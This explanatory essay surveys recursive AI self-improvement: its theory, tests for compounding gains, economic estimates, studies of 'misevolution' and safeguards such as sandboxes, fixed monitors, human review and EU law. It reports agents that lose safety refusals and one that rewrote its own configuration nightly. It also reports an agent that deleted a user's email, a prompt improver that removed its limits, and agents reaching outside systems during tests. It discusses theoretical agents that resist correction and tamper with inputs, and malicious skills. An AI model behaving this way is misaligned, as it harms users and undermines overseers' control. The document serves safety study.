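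Yampolskiy adds some practical difficulties. Most changes are trade-offs, and there may be no right answer to whether a program that got better at chess and worse at poker has improved. A system trying to become more intelligent may need tests that are too hard for it to design. Small faults that don't affect the score can also build up over generations until they damage the system, perhaps including its ability to judge new versions.

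He also presents an argument that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The modification was one of the program's own steps, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The argument must be flawed, because the same reasoning would imply that nobody can learn anything. It confuses "cannot solve it now" with "could never come to solve it". A self-improving system only has to become able to solve some of the problems it cannot solve now.

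### A proposed introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that self-improvement becomes sustainable only above a certain threshold. They draw on John von Neumann's work in the 1940s on machines that build other machines. He observed that a machine below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, whereas one above it may build machines at least as complex as itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that the corresponding requirement for AI is introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes, without reference to conscious experience.

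Their basic construction combines three steps. A simulator $f_T$ runs a given program for at most $T$ steps, an evaluator $V$ judges the run, and a modifier $M$ rewrites the program in response. Together these form a computable rule, so Kleene's theorem supplies a program $\omega$ that applies them to itself:

$$\varphi_{\omega} = \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))}$$

This establishes that such programs exist. It places no conditions on whether $V$ judges well or $M$ makes useful edits.

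The paper's completeness theorem is meant to show that a program of this type can reach any other program through a finite series of self-edits. In the proof, the modifier goes through all possible texts in order until it reaches the target, and the evaluator accepts everything. A final modifier then outputs the target. The proof doesn't address whether the edits improve the program, and the theorem as worded is too strong. Under the paper's definitions, each program follows its own stored modifier, so a program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged never becomes anything else. The proof works only if someone is free to choose the modifier. It supports the weaker claim that the design doesn't permanently protect any part of a program from being rewritten.

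A second theorem concerns what complete self-modification requires. It assumes that the system receives no copy of its code from outside and that it can compute an edit putting any content in any place. Under these assumptions, the system must store a description of itself and have machinery to expand it. That is plausible, but it is some way from the conjecture:

- Real coding agents don't meet the assumption about outside help, because the operating system hands them their files. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this case and treat it as a lack of autonomy.
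- Steady improvement may not require the power to write anything anywhere. Access to the parts worth changing could be enough.
- The proof yields a stored description. It does not show that the system must simulate itself, which is the heart of the proposed threshold.

The paper also proves that its programs are equivalent to Gödel machines and make globally optimal changes. To get this result, it replaces the evaluator with a Gödel machine's proof check and the modifier with its proof searcher. The equivalence therefore follows from the substitution, and the guarantee depends on the same axioms and hard-to-find proofs as a Gödel machine's.

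The threshold remains a conjecture, as the paper states, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. The evidence that current models can introspect is mixed. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Binder and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. They also cite Song and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own judgements of grammar no better than a similar model could. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude from studies like these that current models have only fragments of introspection.

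A program can copy a model's weights exactly, because a computer stores each one as a finite string of bits. One argument that a model cannot fully describe itself is therefore weak. It holds that weights are numbers rather than symbols, so any self-description must be approximate and its errors will grow. The argument is stronger when applied to understanding billions of weights rather than copying them.

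The agent experiments show that some improvement is possible without self-simulation. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests edited agents instead of predicting what they will do. Progress in systems of this kind has so far levelled off, as expected if the conjecture is true, but fixed tasks, noisy scores and frozen models could explain that equally well. To test the conjecture, researchers could ask agents to predict the effect of each edit before running it, and see whether agents that predict better make more progress from the same number of tests.

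### A test for compounding

The other demand in Yampolskiy's definition, that gains must not shrink, is easier to turn into a test. Suppose a system's first round of self-improvement gains 10 points, and each later gain is $r$ times the one before. After $n$ rounds, if $r$ is not 1, the total gain is

$$10 \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is exactly 1, every round gains 10 points. These invented series show how much the ratio matters.

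| Rounds | Total at $r = 0.7$ | Total at $r = 1$ | Total at $r = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 30 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 50 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 32.4 | 100 | 159.4 |
| Without end | 33.3 | No limit | No limit |

At a ratio of 0.7, every round improves the system, but the total gain never passes 33.3 points. After three rounds, someone watching only the best score might see little difference between the three systems.

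Yampolskiy illustrates rapid convergence with a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. If an optimising compiler processes its own code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The philosopher David Chalmers, by contrast, argued that a series of machines, each designing the next, would lead to superintelligence. He assumed that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. Toby Walsh has questioned whether superhuman AI would lead to runaway growth. Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), conceding that it may not but leaning towards thinking it will.

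For this test, the time or cost of completing a task is often a better measure than a benchmark score. A score cannot exceed 100%, so its gains must eventually shrink however good the improver becomes. Each round also needs the same budget, since doubling the computing power could hide a falling ratio. Steady gains alone are not enough, because a fixed improver can produce them while easy improvements remain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* likewise says that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement.

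A fair test would therefore measure the improver directly, by freezing meta agents from several generations and having each one improve the same task agent under the same budget. The Hyperagents experiments came closest with imp@50, but they compared only the first meta agent with evolved ones, which gives one gain instead of the two needed for a ratio. Letting the transferred agents keep editing themselves helped only a little, which suggests a low ratio, although the gains were also getting harder to find.

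### Estimates for AI development as a whole

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues apply a related test to the whole development process, including people and computing power. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

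Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The rate at which $A$ improves is $\dot{A}$, and $C$ stands for the capability of AI systems. An elasticity, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

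The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, which would be negative if earlier discoveries made later ones much harder to find. The second represents a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Research might not accelerate even if it were fully automated, because the sum of the terms could still be below 1. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines, but in this model it might not.

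This sum measures something different from the ratio $r$. If the sum is 0.7, doubling $A$ makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Efficiency then rises without a ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Equal gains in every round, the case $r = 1$ in the table, correspond to a sum of zero, where better algorithms don't speed up research at all.

To estimate the real value, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three factors. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last is the effect of efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. This gives

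$$1 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is approximately the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra point on the index. It must exceed about 0.15. Each point would have to make AI research 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

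Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain this is. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year when all stages of training are included. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their figure of 9%. But they think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain would come to only 4% per point, below the threshold on either estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

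The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is probably higher and still rising. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening now but could begin soon.

Even if acceleration began, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute by 90% reduces the total by 45%. Eliminating it reduces the total by 50%, and then progress stops unless the other stage improves too. An agent that can rewrite its scaffold but not its model may face a similar limit. Better tools and instructions can remove the failures caused by the old ones, after which the remaining failures come from the model.

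## Safety when a system changes after it has been tested

A safety test covers one version of a system. Suppose the developers of the bug-fixing agent check that it refuses to write malicious software and asks before deleting files. Over the next month, the agent saves 200 notes, writes a dozen tools and changes the order of its steps. The developers tested the agent before it made these changes, so their results may not apply to the version now in use.

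Small risks also add up. If each change has an independent 1% chance of disabling a safeguard unnoticed, the chance that at least one of 50 changes does so is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, therefore treat safety as varying over time. A system's expected harm can be below an agreed limit at certification and rise above it later.

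### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in existing self-improving agents. They define misevolution as self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour. Their experiments cover four ways an agent can change itself: training the model, storing memories, making tools and changing the workflow (the order of steps in the scaffold).

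| Route | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How often a computer-using agent completed unsafe tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | How often a coding agent refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | How often agents acted unsafely when they could reuse their own tools | – | 65.5% |
| Workflow | How often a coding system refused to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

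For the model route, the researchers tested several models before and after self-training. Some had used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming tasks and learns from solving them. All became less safe, although their training data contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The agent in the table, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks matched to its ability. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites, but afterwards it did not. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) also gives the figures for SEAgent's unsafe completions, and found no other case of this decline in an agent that works from a screen.

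The memory experiment did not change the model's weights. A coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In a second memory test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a history of earlier actions and their ratings. Agents often copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical agent responded to a gunshot victim with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Without the histories, no model acted unsafely. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the test shows how agents respond to misleading memories but not how often they would form them. In a smaller simulation,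 a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it began giving refunds too freely, shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

To test tool reuse, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second needed more care, for example because a file might come from an attacker. About half of the unsafe results came from faults in the tool itself, and the rest from using a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. The average rate of unsafe tool reuse was 65.5%, and the rate of over 76%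 given in the paper's introduction was the worst model's score. Neither figure measures how much safer the agents would have been if they had written new code each time.

In the workflow experiment, an automated search tried 20 rounds of changes to improve a system's programming score. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and then combined them, a seemingly harmless change similar to one the Darwin Gödel Machine made. When the request was for malicious code, the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often also the most harmful.

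Simple remedies recovered only part of the lost safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. An instruction to consider safety when combining answers raised the workflow's refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

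### What later studies found

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On one test of web browsing, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% as it accumulated memories. Because longer prompts can change a model's behavior whatever they contain, the researchers also tried replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%.

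The content of the memories therefore seems to be responsible. Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent learns from memories of completed tasks how to proceed but not when to stop. In some cases the memories only helped the agent produce valid commands, so it completed a harmful task that it had previously lacked the skill to finish. This accounted for 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases in a simulated household, depending on the model. An agent can thus become more dangerous by becoming more capable, even if it is no more willing to cause harm.

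Storing examples of refusals reduced the problem but also made agents refuse harmless requests. The developers of the bug-fixing agent could face the same trade-off. If the agent stores every refusal to touch a password file, it may stop fixing real faults in login code.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated personal assistants that could change their instructions, memory procedures or tools. The assistants first worked on ordinary tasks and learned from feedback. The researchers then switched off further changes and compared them with unchanged copies on tasks that tested privacy and caution. The changed assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged ones failed none.

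That comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the changed assistant failed. Across all the tasks their search generated, changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). The eight-point gap is a better guide, although these tasks also came from a search for failures. Changes to tools and skills caused the most failures. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, so anyone who forgot to ask would expose them.

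### Modules from other people

An agent that installs skills, tools or other modules written by other people takes on a further risk, because a module's author may be careless or malicious. The agent may run the module with all its own permissions. A harmful module can behave normally during tests and cause damage only under certain conditions. The agent would then get full marks on a benchmark, and an outer loop that selects by score might favour the version with the harmful module. Even a sound module can become unsafe if its author later changes it.

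Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would notice malicious code. They hid harmful instructions in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, but still accepted nearly a third of the samples.

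ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that can manage email and files. Sheth and colleagues cite reports that ClawHub grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of OpenClaw's launch, and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit, so the count doesn't show how many skills were malicious or how many users were harmed. Still, the collection seems to have grown faster than people could check it. Users can also install skills that remove a safeguard by letting an agent edit its own instructions and memory without asking them.

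### Would a system protect its goals?

A system that can edit everything about itself might edit its goals. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable agent would usually avoid this. For example, an agent that wants to win chess games expects to win fewer if its future self no longer cares about winning, so it has a reason to protect its current goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future. Their agents choose actions to maximise an expected total

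$$V = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, u_k\right]$$

where $u_k$ is the utility at step $k$, between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Two choices matter: whether the agent measures future utility with its current goal or its changed one, and whether it takes into account that a change will alter its later actions.

Suppose a chess program can replace its goal with one that gives full utility whatever happens. In this invented example, $\gamma$ is 0.9. Measured by its original goal, the program's expected utility per step is 0.5 if it keeps playing to win, and 0.1 if it adopts the new goal and plays carelessly. It makes the current move well in either case.

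| Type of agent | How it judges the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the new goal | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By the old goal, assuming its play will not change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By the old goal, expecting careless play | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal so that every later step counts as a success. The ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted.

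*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that a realistic agent will keep its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues proved, without that condition, that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it changes to will also choose optimal actions by the original goal. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations, and its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification.

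This stability is a disadvantage if the original goal is wrong. A realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct it, since a corrected agent would do worse by the old standard. It might also stop itself from learning better values. And the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the board always shows a win, because that changes the agent's information rather than its goal.

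The proofs concern ideal agents that know what each self-modification will do, so they don't transfer directly to systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents edit their code because they are prompted to, and nothing in the outer loop requires them to compare possible futures or protect a goal. The loop does resemble a realistic agent in one respect, since it judges each changed version by its behavior, using the same score as before. However, this protects only what the score measures. In the workflow experiment, the search selected for programming ability, and the system became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

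*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the designers want, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but humans pursue food and sex for their own sake, even when overeating harms them or contraception prevents reproduction. A search over agents could likewise produce goals that match the score during testing but diverge from it elsewhere. Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect their goals would become relevant if a model inside such a system had goals of its own and could recognise edits that threatened them. A benchmark might not reveal that the model was protecting a goal, because the same edit could also raise the score.

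### Isolation and records

Isolation means running each version where it cannot affect anything else. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to the network and the host computer, and put a strict time limit on each run. If a new version deletes files by mistake, it deletes only disposable copies. However, the agent cannot practise with live websites, real accounts or real users, so the tests may miss faults that appear only in ordinary use. A sandbox must also be set up correctly and have no weak points. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents reached the systems of outside organisations during security tests in 2026.

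Isolation protects people only while the agent stays in the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues did not use their evolved agents in real software projects, but a company that wants its bug-fixing agent to work on live code cannot keep it fully isolated.

A record of every change, such as the Darwin machine's archive, lets people find when a fault appeared and return to an earlier version. The records are easy to store but take time to read. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its users took two weeks to notice the change in behaviour.

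Rollback works best when one identifiable change caused the problem. The customer-service agent with the refund habit could return to its memory from round 50. When a system declines gradually, as the self-trained models did, there is no obvious version to restore, and going back far enough may throw away most of the useful learning. Records of edited weights are also much harder to interpret than records of edited code. Restoring an earlier agent does not recover private data that a later one has disclosed.

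### A part that the system cannot edit

Developers can put a check where the agent has no permission to change it. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. An agent could not remove this check in the way that STOP's improver removed the limits in its prompt. SICA's overseer lacked this protection.

A fixed component cannot adapt by itself, so people must maintain it as the agent acquires new abilities. It can also fail if the agent controls the component's inputs. The Darwin machine's check for fabricated tool use failed this way.

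An instruction in a prompt is a much weaker safeguard than a permission enforced by separate software. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the program shortened the stored text and lost that instruction. The agent then began deleting messages, and the user could not stop it remotely. Software that required the user's confirmation for every deletion would still have blocked them.

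A fixed monitor can also check an agent's written reasoning for warning signs. Das and colleagues built one that caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. An agent can reason carefully and still cause harm by calling a tool with a hidden fault, so developers also need to inspect the tool and its output.

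### Safety as part of the score

An outer loop can run safety tests on each version and reject those that do badly. This addresses the main weakness of the workflow search, which did not reward preserving refusals. If programming ability counts for 80% of the total score and safety for 20%, a 10-point gain in ability offsets a 40-point loss in safety. A minimum safety score prevents this trade-off, though chance variation in test results may lead the loop to reject some safe versions and accept some unsafe ones.

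Detecting rare failures takes many tests. If a version passes 60 independent safety tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If a search produces 80 versions, testing each one this thoroughly would take 240,000 tests. Running a short set of tests on every version, and the long set only on a version that people intend to use, would take fewer tests.

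Safety scores are also open to reward hacking, and a test made up only of harmful requests can favour versions that refuse everything. Developers therefore need to include harmless requests, some of which resemble harmful ones, and to hold back some tests that the search never uses to select versions.

### Approval by a person

Fan and colleagues propose that a person review every new version of a model that edits its own weights. Such a reviewer can consider things that no test measures.

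The time needed for human review depends on how often the system changes. At half an hour per version, reviewing 80 new versions of a coding agent would take 40 hours. Paying for that time would be affordable compared with the $22,000 spent on the Darwin machine's main run. Reviewing the thousands of programs in an AlphaEvolve search, or every note that an assistant saves, would be impractical. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate human preferences so that people need to judge fewer cases. That saves time, but it replaces some of the human judgement with another automatic evaluator.

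Reviewers can also approve a harmful change because it looks reasonable. Few people reading the workflow with three attempts would have guessed that it refuses fewer harmful requests. Approval is more useful when reviewers see test results alongside the code, including a comparison with the previous version on the same safety tasks.

An agent that must wait for approval is less autonomous, and *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* excludes a human veto from its definition of autonomy. The survey treats it as an open question whether a loop with no human input can stay safe through repeated changes.

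### Control and open-ended search

Many of these safeguards limit what a search can try, but open-ended search relies on trying things whose value nobody can predict. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this conflict with two imaginary societies working towards the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, which speeds up discovery but spreads knowledge of new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist may study and share, which probably prevents many useful discoveries along with the dangerous ones.

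The designer of an open-ended search influences its results indirectly, much as a regulator influences an economy. Experience with living things suggests that this sometimes works. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused widespread ecological damage. Because this evidence is mixed, Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations for AI.

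Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody can check an open-ended system's future behaviour in advance, because they define such a system partly by its continued novelty. Whatever an observer has learned so far, the system will eventually produce something harder to predict. They also conclude that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma in which improving any two must worsen the third.

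The first conclusion follows largely from the definition, so it applies fully only to systems that keep producing novelty, and existing self-improving agents have mostly levelled off. Unpredictable results are also not always dangerous. The next mathematical proof a system finds may be impossible to predict, but a proof checker can confirm that it is valid, and the proof has no access to outside systems such as email. The trilemma is plausible for a system that already makes the best use of its resources. A badly designed system could improve in all three respects at once, for example by removing a faulty tool that wastes time, blocks new approaches and leaks data.

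Sheth and colleagues suggest that developers could limit how far each version may differ from known safe ones, or how much complexity a single step may add. Such limits may block useful intermediate versions, including temporary declines like those on the path to the Darwin machine's best agent. One compromise is to tolerate poor safety scores inside a secure sandbox and apply the strict standard before release. This restricts the search less, but it depends heavily on the sandbox and would be reckless for versions that could do serious damage if they escaped.

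Self-improvement might also make systems safer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system could search for better safeguards or more understandable code if its score rewarded them. Their run to reduce invented tool use had mixed results, which partly support this argument. Open-ended search can also generate unusual attacks that help developers find weaknesses in other models. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit but reply that the same search may produce failures outside tested conditions. The case for safer self-improvement is therefore strongest when people can measure the safety property reliably and the system cannot change the measurement.

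### Changes after release in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for changes made after release. They matter most for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, which include human oversight, accuracy and automatic record-keeping.

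A later change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with those requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If another company makes the modification, that company generally takes on the provider's legal duties.

Under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, covered them in the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, and monitor their systems after release.

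This exception suits an agent that changes within narrow limits. A provider could specify which notes a recruitment assistant may save, how they may affect its decisions and which tests it must continue to pass. A provider would probably find it harder to determine in advance the changes of an agent that invents new tools and rewrites its own workflow. It could list the files the agent may edit, but that would reveal little about how the agent will change. The Act does not state how specific the description must be for such agents, so providers and regulators will have to decide.

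General-purpose AI models, including the foundation models inside most agents, come under separate rules. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. The rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Direct edits to weights, like those that Fan and colleagues studied, would use far less than that, however much they changed the model's behaviour.
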